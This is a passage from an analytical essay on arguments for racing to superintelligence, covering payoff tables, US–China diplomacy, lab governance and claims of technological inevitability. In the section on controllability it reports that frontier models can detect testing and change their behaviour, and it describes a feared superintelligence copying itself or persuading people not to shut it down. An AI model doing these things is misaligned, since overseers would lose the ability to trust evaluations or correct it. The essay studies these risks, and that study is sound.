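Katzke and Futerman also see a danger inside the winning country. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it would give whoever commanded it, whether a company, a project leader or a security agency, the same advantage over fellow citizens, making a coup easier. An American system might still be better than a Chinese one, but a democracy that built superintelligence quickly and in secret might not stay democratic.

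A firm's claim to be safer than its rivals is also hard to accept without evidence. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its models breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the breaches itself, and other firms may have found fewer because they looked less carefully, so Anthropic may still be safer than its rivals.

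Racing can also remove the safety advantage that was meant to justify it, because a developer that cuts testing to stay ahead of a careless rival raises its own $a$ towards the rival's $b$.

### Would the rival hold back too?

The argument also assumes that the rival would carry on whatever the other side did. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The tables list the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second. The numbers are invented, and at first only their order matters.

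| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **US races** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises can't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its word.

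Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, put this reading in their title. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives it a formula. A country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, multiplied by a factor $\psi$ for the strength of the rivalry:

$$U_i=m_i-\psi m_j$$

A country that pauses while its rival continues must lose by this measure, but only because the formula has no term for a disaster. The paper justifies the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a future one. Governments may think this way, but that doesn't show they are right.

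Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous, even for the winner. The second table changes only that payoff, from 10 to 4.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back, but it still does better by racing if China races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. In 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggested that competition between AI companies might be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which case trust between them would help.

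Katzke and Futerman argue for the second table. They argue that a state would race for superintelligence only if it expected a decisive military advantage, and that the same prospect makes the race dangerous. A rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it would have less need to attack, but the first state would lose its lead. Losing control of a system powerful enough to defeat every army would also be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one.

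The risk needed to make joint restraint stable depends on how bad officials think losing control of the system would be. Suppose that winning is worth 10 if the winner keeps control, joint restraint is worth 6, and losing control is worth −30. A 15 per cent chance of losing control lowers the value of racing alone to 4, and any chance above 10 per cent brings it below 6, which makes joint restraint stable. But if officials think losing control is no worse than losing to their rival, which is worth 0 here, the threshold is 40 per cent. Two governments could therefore agree on the chance of losing control and still have different incentives. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason as some did in the Cold War, when "Better dead than Red" meant preferring the risk of nuclear war to defeat.

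A moderate risk of disaster may turn the race into a dilemma without stopping it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice earns more in every round, whatever the other player does. With no risk of disaster, two unsafe players also earn more than two safe ones. Once an unsafe player's risk of disaster over the whole race exceeds about 13 per cent, two safe players do better overall, but the unsafe choice still earns more in each round.

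Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, lower the payoff from racing alone for a different reason. They doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because a rival only slightly behind could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. In the table that allows for this doubt, racing alone has a payoff of 3, the same as joint restraint, while joint racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint alone has a payoff of 0. With these payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back and is sometimes better, so a cautious government would still race. Their case against racing therefore depends more on their other argument, that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

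### What each side must believe

In the assurance game, each side's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call this probability $q$. Holding back is better if

$$6q>4q+3(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above 60 per cent. If joint restraint is much better than the alternatives, much less trust is enough. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraint alone, and the threshold falls to 11 per cent. They conclude that verification (checking that the other side is keeping an agreement) doesn't have to be perfect.

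Many arms treaties have failed because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating might also have revealed military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could not police AI in general, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are both widespread. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to monitor, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing.

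Danger can also make checking unnecessary. If both sides thought racing together was worse than being left behind (a payoff below 0 in the second table), each would hold back whatever the other did. A race is unavoidable in the first table, avoidable with enough trust in the second, and irrational if the danger is extreme. Which case applies depends on facts about AI that nobody knows yet, and on what the two governments believe about them.

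### Are the United States and China racing?

A lot of evidence supports the prisoner's dilemma reading. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The US government's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the contest will intensify as AGI gets closer. On the Chinese side, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a plan by the Bank of China to invest a trillion yuan, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which it would have little reason to do if it were not competing.

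The case for the assurance game starts from the distinction between competing in AI and racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments showed that it was pursuing an AGI race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies, which benefit if governments fear falling behind. On this view, the actual race is mainly between American companies.

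Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that researchers still move between countries and laboratories, and that developers give away many frontier models. States in an all-out race would probably prevent both. Xiaomi's decision to publish its best model fits this account better than that of a secret national project.

Ó hÉigeartaigh could study only public information, so a secret programme remains possible. China's plans could also change quickly, since its firms are already close behind. The evidence suggests only that China had not visibly committed itself to a race for superintelligence. China would be most likely to match American restraint in that situation.

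In September 2026 the two governments began to talk about the subject. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They planned another exchange by November. Neither government accepted a limit on development, and days later Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. But in an assurance game an incident channel still has some value, because it gives each side a little evidence about what the other fears.

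### How belief in a race can start one

Beliefs about the rival can decide the outcome of an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Suppose both governments think there is a 70 per cent chance that the other will hold back. With the numbers in the second table, both hold back. Then speeches about an unavoidable race lower both estimates to 50 per cent. Both start racing, although the technology hasn't changed, and each concludes from the other's racing that the speeches were right.

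Fisher and Severini describe the same process in general terms. Believing that AGI is inevitable puts firms and states under strong pressure to build it first. If AGI becomes inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

OpenAI's origin is a small example. In a 2015 email later released in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that year, and some of its staff later left to found Anthropic. People trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands had increased the number of leading laboratories from one to three. Google would have kept developing AI without these competitors, though it might have moved more slowly.

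The belief also affects domestic law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should minimise rules on their own developers because outrunning a foreign rival matters most. It finds this view mainly in the United States but also in China, and argues that the view reduces international efforts to statements of principle. It also makes verification harder, because a government that has given up inspecting its own laboratories has little evidence to show a foreign government.

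### Public authority over private builders

Companies, not governments, build the frontier models, and the cost of training favours a few owners. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay by an AI safety researcher, asks whether the "country of geniuses" that Amodei imagines in a data centre would be ruled by the company that owns the building or by the AI itself. The essay predicts ever larger systems but argues that this does not settle who holds power, because legislators and institutions can decide how to trade efficiency and safety against people's freedom. Computers in the 1960s were also huge and belonged to large organisations, but cheap personal computers later spread them widely. Ownership of frontier AI has so far become more concentrated, though downloadable models work against that trend.

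Governments are still deciding how much authority to take. The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order changes and take a model off the European market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, though losing its European customers would probably do the firm more harm. But the Act mainly covers models that firms put on the European market, so it has little hold over a model that a company uses only in its American laboratories. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

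The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported the signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. A firm that thinks its rivals are cheating could therefore leave with little consequence, a weakness that verification is meant to remove.

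In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. New York State has gone further than the federal government with the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some of the companies have themselves asked for binding rules, including the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

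Who governs AI therefore differs from place to place, and may change in a few years. The European Commission has legal powers over AI firms that are mostly American. The US government has jurisdiction over those firms too, but has so far chosen not to bind them.

### Can any human group govern a superintelligence?

All these institutions assume that someone can direct the systems. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy denies this for superintelligence. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and describes four kinds of control:

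- **Explicit:** the car obeys literally and stops in the middle of the motorway.
- **Implicit:** it stops at the first safe place.
- **Aligned:** it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- **Delegated:** it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because it thinks exercise would help.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger decides less as the car behaves more sensibly. He concludes that people can't have both full control and full safety. He also argues that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be controlled, and that those who want to build it should have to show this first.

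One of his arguments, which resembles a logical proof, is that no AI can be perfectly obedient. An AI given the order "Disobey!" would disobey whether it followed the order or refused it. This is correct but shows very little. Soldiers couldn't carry out that order either, and armies still work. People need a system that follows the orders they care about, including an order to stop.

He also relies on results in computer science which show that no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. But engineers wouldn't need such a method if they built only programs whose behaviour they could check, as they build bridges they can analyse. This reply works for future systems designed to be checked, but not for today's models, whose goals nobody can yet read.

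The simplest argument that people couldn't control a superintelligence compares its abilities with theirs. Rendall and colleagues say that expecting people to control a superintelligence determined to resist them is like expecting small children to control an adult. They think it could copy itself over the internet or persuade people not to switch it off. But people would start with an advantage that children lack, because they would design the system, test it in thousands of simulated situations and choose which versions to keep. This advantage matters only if the tests reveal what a system will do later, and Rendall and colleagues report that frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

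The argument also depends on the system being "determined to resist". A superintelligence that wanted people to stay in charge would be no harder to govern than a loyal expert who knows far more than the minister he advises. So the dispute is again about whether developers can instil such goals, and keep them in place, before the system is too capable to correct. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That is serious concern, but far from agreement that nobody could ever control such a system.

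If Yampolskiy is right, the "someone worse" argument fails, because the builder's good intentions would not affect the result. American and Chinese superintelligence would be equally dangerous, so winning the race would not prevent a loss of control. Borretti thinks that if Americans can understand this, so can the Chinese government, which has as much reason as any other not to destroy itself.

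## Where do arguments slide from one sense to another?

People who say "someone worse will build it" assume that AI will arrive and conclude something about who should build it. Many published arguments similarly offer evidence for one claim about AI and conclude another. This isn't always a mistake, since the writer may have left out a true premise that seemed obvious. To check, a reader can write down the claim the evidence supports, the claim the writer concludes, and the premise that would connect them.

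### From the telephone to full automation

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett and colleagues start with simultaneous invention and, five steps later, invite software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable".

| What the evidence supports | What they conclude | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two people often reach the same invention at about the same time | Technologies appear soon after they become possible | People seldom neglect a feasible invention for long |
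| Societies with no contact developed many of the same things | Humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order, whatever anyone chooses | Most problems have one good solution, and joint decisions can't change the order |
| Governments failed to suppress printing, machinery exports and encryption | Nobody can forgo a technology that gives quick, overwhelming advantages | Preventing an invention is as hard as containing one that exists |
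| Machines could in principle do any task, and wouldn't need a person present | Full automation is inevitable | Machines will do nearly every job well and cheaply in practice, and people with good tools won't be able to compete |
| Automation could bring great wealth and medical cures | People should hasten it | Most people will share in the gains, and going faster won't add much danger |

Barnett and colleagues' boldest conclusion is about order. They expect people to end up with much the same inventions whatever they choose, and to reach them "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way". They support this with the idea of a tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses. But a tech tree fixes only part of the order. If electricity makes ten inventions possible and none of the ten depends on another, people could make them in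 10!, or about 3.6 million, different orders.

The wording also gets stronger as the argument proceeds. Barnett and colleagues infer from the similarities between the Aztecs and the Spaniards that there is "often" only one efficient way to solve a problem. Two sentences later, they write that certain technologies and social structures "must" emerge at given stages of development.

People who argue that technologies are inevitable then have to explain why nuclear power and human cloning have been restricted. They do this by narrowing the claim to technologies with quick, overwhelming advantages. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but much of the earlier evidence is no longer relevant to it. They did not choose the Hall–Héroult process for aluminium, for example, as a technology that governments had tried and failed to stop.

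Barnett and colleagues open by saying that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. Yet they also say that barriers to a technology "will only delay the inevitable", and later that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use may be possible. By their own account, then, people could also slow the technology down or regulate its use.

A sympathetic reader can remove most of this tension. "Roughly" leaves room for delays, so Barnett and colleagues may mean that full automation is certain to come but its date can change. They also give reasons for thinking it good that don't depend on its being inevitable, including longer lives and an end to chronic pain. It is then consistent for them to argue that automation will come, that it will be good, and that sooner is therefore better. The timing could matter a lot. If full automation would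 prevent a tenth of the world's 170,000 or so daily deaths, bringing it forward by a month would save about half a million lives.

On this reading, though, the advice hardly depends on inevitability. If full automation is good and hurrying is safe, people should hurry even if they could have prevented it. If it is bad, its inevitability is a reason to delay it as long as possible. Barnett and colleagues' recommendation depends mainly on whether automation will be good, but they spend only a paragraph or so on that question and most of the essay on whether automation will come.

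### Two replies to Mechanize

Luke Drago replied to the essay section by section in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks that Barnett and colleagues use a similar doctrine to excuse themselves from blame. He too has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, which builds AI models meant to serve individual users.

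Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that civilisations made independently. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts, even though they had long paved roads. The example supports both sides, because the idea of the wheel arrived independently, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but its use for transport did not follow. Drago also mentions a Greek machine of the second century BC that tracked the movements of the heavens. Nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century, even though people had already known how.

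He calls the narrowed claim unfalsifiable, because if people develop a technology, that seems to prove that its advantages were overwhelming, and if they don't, that seems to prove that they weren't. The warning is fair, but Barnett and colleagues do give a separate reason in the case of cloning, that its benefits would take decades to arrive. Their rule would be testable if they rated a technology's advantages before knowing whether people would develop it.

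Drago most effectively challenges the idea that a technology either has good substitutes or doesn't. For a long time, nothing could replace fossil fuels cheaply. Then governments and investors funded solar and wind power while they were still uncompetitive, and they became cheap. So people can sometimes create the substitute that lets them restrict a technology.

He says that AI's own history shows the same freedom. Google published its transformer research when it could have kept it secret, and donors paid for OpenAI without expecting a return. Drago thinks these decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. But it is easier to bring a date forward than to put it back. If $n$ groups would each reach some milestone at times $T_1,\dots,T_n$, the world reaches it at

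$$T=\min(T_1,\dots,T_n)$$

Suppose three groups would take 10, 11 and 12 years to build the same AI system. If the slowest group doubles its speed, it finishes in 6 years, and the system arrives four years earlier. If the fastest group gives up instead, the system arrives only one year later. Drago's examples of acceleration are therefore weak evidence that anyone could slow AI down by much.

For the future, he proposes supporting AI that assists people so that it can compete with AI that replaces them. Assistive tools have more potential customers than automation does, so their makers might learn and cut costs faster. He wants to act while ordinary people still have money to spend on such tools. He relies partly on the clumsiness of AI agents in 2025, which didn't predict well how they would perform even in 2026, and he admits that he can't guarantee success. He shows that another path is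 possible, but to call full automation unlikely, he would also have to show that firms will take that path and stay on it.

*Water Above the Ocean* accepts far more technological determinism. Whether a society grows rice or wheat, or uses ploughs or hoes, affects how its people organise themselves and how they treat women. The blogger therefore expects AI to shape society too, and worries for that reason. Governments that need their citizens' work have a reason to treat them well, and automation would remove it. Someone can thus believe that technology largely decides how societies turn out and still reject the conclusion that "we should be glad".

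Drago quotes an article in which Barnett himself put the chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Mechanize has since argued that governments will share out the wealth, as they already do through income tax. The last step of the essay depends on this premise but leaves it out, and the historical evidence for it comes from states that needed their workers.

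*Water Above the Ocean* also answers Mechanize's picture of a stream running to the valley floor. It points out that plenty of water is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, with some ice frozen for over a million years, and that the Amish still live without much modern technology. These are good examples of people not adopting a technology, but they are weak evidence that it won't arrive, since one builder is enough for that. The comparison with the end of British rule works better. The blogger thinks that Britain was bound to lose its large colonies eventually, but Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even when an outcome is inevitable, the way it happens can be good or terrible. The blogger doesn't want the United States to stop AI on its own, and thinks that delaying technologies such as self-driving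 cars will cause deaths, but says that anyone who wants to go faster owes the public an argument for it.

### Altman's confidence

Sam Altman's 2019 remark, "Technology happens because it is possible", is an example of the slide from possible to certain. Every technology that exists was possible, but whether a possible technology will be built also depends on whether people will pay for it or stop it.

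Altman was paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, so he may have been talking about motives, and scientists often do build things because they can. But Garrison Lovely, who quotes the remark in a Guardian essay, answers that the United States built the bomb because it wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who isn't sure when, or even if, anyone would have built one without the wartime project. Lovely also says that GPT-2, a forerunner of GPT-4, came more than a decade after there was enough computing power to train it, because people didn't know whether it was worth doing. Barnett and colleagues put the lag for GPT-4 at two years. The two cases suggest that a technology arrives soon after it becomes possible only when somebody already expects it to be worth the money.

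Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds the same belief in inevitability in Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* (2024). Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and says the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett argues that a path implies a destination that was already there, and that a list of ages makes AGI look like the next in a series. He also calls the sentence "deep learning worked" passive. The verb is active, but he is right that the sentence leaves out the people who made expensive bets on deep learning.

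The list of ages is weak evidence that AGI will come next. Historians name an age after it has happened, so every age on the list will look like a stage that people had to pass through. To support his conclusion, Altman needs evidence that present methods will keep improving and that people will keep paying for them.

But Barkett's reading also goes further than the text. Altman makes human will one of the conditions. He writes that superintelligence may be a few thousand days away and could take longer, but that he is confident of getting there. This is a forecast of arrival with a loose date, and it doesn't imply that people couldn't prevent the event.

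Barkett's case against Dario Amodei is weaker still. In a section on the inevitability of AGI, Barkett quotes the phrase "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency" from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, also published in 2024. Amodei was describing how humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, and he expressly declined to call even that inevitable.

### Did Amodei change his mind?

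In January, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a September essay, he asked developers to take an extra year or two. The two essays partly concern different claims, although the second looks like a reversal of the first.

One of the two reasons Amodei gave in his January essay was that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from data and raw computing power. This is a reason to expect somebody to build them eventually, but it doesn't show that nobody can affect the date, because anyone who can limit computing power can slow development. Amodei seems to accept this, since the same essay proposes denying advanced chips to authoritarian states to give democracies a few years' lead, some of which they could use to build more carefully.

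His other reason was that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and nobody could persuade them to stop. That is an argument against stopping unless all the relevant countries join in, but it doesn't rule out slowing down by less than the lead.

In September he still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but his view on slowing down had changed. A year or two is a substantial delay for someone who expects progress as fast as he does, and he now wanted democracies to seek agreements with the governments that he had seen no way of persuading in January.

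The obstacles had changed as well. In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that pausing was "just not possible", partly because trillions of dollars of capital were lined up against even small proposals. In another essay on his website, he recalls that when AI's effects were not yet visible, he found it hard to convince most policymakers of anything but a hands-off approach. Both obstacles were other people's choices, so "not possible" meant something like "not possible while these people think as they do". After the security incidents of summer 2026, several rival executives supported a slowdown, and one of the obstacles shrank.

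Amodei can also use the word carefully. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, quotes a passage from the January essay about employers, who can use AI either to cut staff or to do more with the staff they have. Amodei writes that the market "will inevitably produce both eventually", but that there is some room to steer firms towards doing more. He says what will happen, gives it a loose date and identifies what people can still influence.

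### A senator's forecast

Readers can also mistake a speaker's prediction for a belief in inevitability. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She concludes that industry witnesses presented AI as inevitable and that senators took up the idea.

Leach's main example is the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal. Speaking of experts who wanted a pause in AI development, he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." She takes this as a belief in technological inevitability that led him to think Congress could not slow or meaningfully shape AI.

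Blumenthal's words support only a forecast that nobody would pause. He compared the situation to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers, which explains why companies were unlikely to stop on their own and is also a reason to write rules. Altman told the first hearing that a government agency should license the most capable models, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing system. These proposals count against Leach's claim that neither Blumenthal nor Altman would consider regulation to slow development or limit the companies' power, because an agency that can refuse a licence can limit a company's power.

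Leach does have a point about who was speaking. A weather forecaster can't cause rain, but a senator who predicts that Congress will not act helps decide whether it does. If enough senators predict inaction and therefore don't try to pass anything, the prediction will come true even though they could have acted.

Other testimony fits Leach's reading better. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the genie was out of the bottle because anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button. This is true of software already published, but it doesn't follow that governments can't restrict future frontier models, which need large numbers of the chips Nvidia sells. Altman offered a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adjust, and building something very powerful in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that he left out the option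 of not building it, though she admits that he never called AI inevitable.

Leach also sees a contradiction when companies call AI unstoppable and then warn that regulation would stifle it. The two statements are compatible if the first is about AI's arrival and the second is about the American lead, which Dally asked senators to preserve. AI's arrival could be nearly certain even if that lead were fragile. But a witness who means this has to defend the claim about the lead separately, because evidence that AI can't be stopped doesn't show that regulation would give China the lead.

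### The same fault among the sceptics

Lovely's essay in The Guardian is headlined "Human-level AI is not inevitable", and he writes that no technology is. But most of his evidence is about limiting technologies that already existed. Biologists halted experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the 1970s, then resumed them under rules. Governments abandoned most of the roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes, and treaties helped to cut the world's stockpile to less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. An environmental campaign helped to close over a third of American coal plants in five years.

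These cases show that people can delay a technology, restrict who has it or use less of it. They don't show that people can prevent an invention for good, because the DNA experiments, the bombs and the coal plants all existed. Human cloning is a better example of prevention, but the restraint has not lasted long. To conclude that AGI may never arrive, Lovely would need to assume that restraint can last for centuries.

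He acknowledges this late in the essay, granting that if humans survive for many millennia, nobody can rule out that they will build AGI. He says his opponents really mean that AGI is imminent and resistance is futile, and replies that it matters whether it takes five years or a hundred. His evidence supports that conclusion fairly well. The headline and the essay's flat statement about all technology are stronger than he needs.

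Lovely also says that people who call AGI inevitable really mean that the popular will shouldn't matter. Some may mean that, but others expect AGI and dread it. Borretti describes such people when he complains that many AI safety researchers prepare for superintelligence without considering whether to prevent it.

Borretti's main argument shows that governments could stop AGI, not that they will. He makes a similar jump when he answers the objection that nobody will leave a trillion dollars on the ground. He replies that the benefits of superintelligence will not go to humanity. If he is right, humanity has a strong reason to refuse to build it. But the people who decide whether to build it may expect to benefit, so a good reason for everyone to stop is weak evidence that they will stop.

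His argument against the idea that history has a set course is stronger. He says the trends people cite for superintelligence would also fit other futures, such as one in which people upgrade their own minds. That is good evidence that the form of AI isn't fixed, although one of those futures could still be much more likely than the rest.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, published *Artificial Power* in 2025. Most of the report concerns form and control, and it usually makes this clear by denying that "the current trajectory" of AI is inevitable. Its evidence includes court rulings that Google held illegal monopolies, and campaigns in which workers influenced how employers use AI. These examples show that who holds power over AI can change, though less easily than the institute hoped. Judges later declined to make Google sell its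 Chrome browser, and ruled for Meta in another case that the report had counted as a win.

In its chapter on AGI, the AI Now Institute cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about current approaches, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI within ten years by another method. To use the survey as evidence against early arrival, the report must also assume that a new method would take a long time to find, which seems plausible but isn't in the survey.

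The report points out a related inconsistency in AI companies' arguments. They treat progress in today's models as proof that AGI is near, but when critics point to those models' mistakes, the companies reply that AGI will be something new. If AGI will be very different from today's models, both the successes and the failures of those models are weak evidence about when it will come.

Drago, Lovely, Leach and the AI Now Institute all point out that companies benefit from calling AI inevitable, because the claim attracts investors and recruits and discourages regulators. That is a good reason to check the companies' evidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, any more than Drago's interest in selling assistive AI shows that he is.

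### Seven recurring slides

Each slide in the table has at least one example, either above or in the race argument. The last column lists what the speaker would have to show.

| From | To | Example | Premise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible | It is certain | Altman's 2019 remark | Someone will want it enough to build it, and nobody will stop them for good |
| Eventually | Soon | Machines will surpass people within a million years, so we should build superintelligence now (an argument that Borretti attacks) | The chance is already high, and people can't lower it |
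| Some AI | This AI | Barnett and colleagues on agents that replace workers; the AI Now Institute, in reverse, on the limits of present methods | No other design can compete, or, in reverse, no other design will work soon |
| Someone will build it | We should be the ones | "Someone worse will" | A rival is close behind and won't hold back, and our version will be safer |
| It is hard to stop | Nobody can shape it | Dally on the genie | Whatever defeats a ban also defeats rules on speed, design and use |
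| It will happen | It should happen | "We should be glad" | The result is good for the people it affects, and sooner is no worse than later |
| Another path is open | AI is unlikely to arrive | Lovely's headline; Drago on assistive AI, if a reader takes it as a forecast | People will take the other path and stay on it |

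## If AI is inevitable, does it matter what anyone does?

Some people who expect advanced AI to arrive whatever they do conclude that they may as well help build it. Others conclude that resisting is pointless. Greek philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything.

### The idle argument

Cicero's *de Fato* (44 BC) gives the argument as advice to a sick man. If you are fated to recover, you will, whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero adds that the argument also works without the word "fate", as long as it has always been either true or false that you will recover. Someone today could therefore argue that it is already either true or false that someone will build AGI by 2040, so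 it doesn't matter whether an engineer takes a job or a campaigner protests.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected this argument. He thought some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Others are compound. Laius can't be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", or fated together. A patient may be fated to recover only because he is also fated to call the doctor.

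Knowing that advanced AI will arrive wouldn't tell us that it would arrive whatever people did, just as knowing that a patient will recover doesn't tell us that he would recover without treatment. Advanced AI may be predictable because people will work to build it. Forecasters expect rapid progress partly because they expect thousands of engineers to keep working and investors to keep paying them, so their forecasts can't show that this work makes no difference.

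Drago uses the idle argument against Mechanize. If its founders truly thought full automation was inevitable, he says, they wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about, yet they publish essays to recruit engineers. He compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to help bring it about. Chrysippus's reply shows that neither is being inconsistent, since Marx could think the revolution would come because people like him called for it. But Mechanize would then have to admit that its recruits are part of the cause, and that automation might come later, or differently, if enough engineers refused to join.

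Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus had missed a deeper problem. If earlier causes settle everything, including whether you call the doctor, then nothing is in your power. Carneades thought that some things plainly are, so he denied that everything happens by fate. Chrysippus wanted to keep both fate and choice. According to Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a Roman miscellany of the second century AD, Chrysippus held that fate is unalterable but that people have control over their plans and decisions. We don't need to settle this dispute about free will to decide what to do about AI, because an action can make a difference even if it was fated, just as medicine can work on a patient who was always going to take it.

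### How much difference does one laboratory make?

Milo can't wrestle without an opponent, but almost any wrestler will do. Likewise, advanced AI may need builders but no particular builder. "If I don't build it, someone else will" is therefore a better argument than the idle argument, because it depends on a claim about other people that may be true.

Suppose that five laboratories each have a 4 per cent yearly hazard of building advanced AI first, meaning the chance per year given that nobody has built it yet. The hazards are constant and independent, so they add up to 20 per cent. If $n$ laboratories each have hazard $h$, the expected wait is

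$$\frac{1}{nh}$$

which here is 1/0.20, or 5 years. If one laboratory withdraws and nobody replaces it, the wait becomes 1/0.16, or 6.25 years. The chance that the withdrawn laboratory is first falls from 20 per cent to zero, and each of the others now has a 25 per cent chance. The chance of arrival within ten years falls from 86 to 80 per cent, but eventual arrival stays certain.

If a director withdrew the firm, AI would still arrive, but the expected date would be 15 months later and the firm would not build it. The director therefore can't say "it will happen anyway" about AI's date or its builder, only about its arrival.

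If a laboratory stopped developing AI, others would react. Rivals might speed up, its staff might join them, or another laboratory might follow its example.

| What happens after one laboratory withdraws | Combined yearly hazard | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes up for it | 16% | 6.25 years |
| Rivals gain half of its lost hazard, for example by hiring its staff | 18% | 5.6 years |
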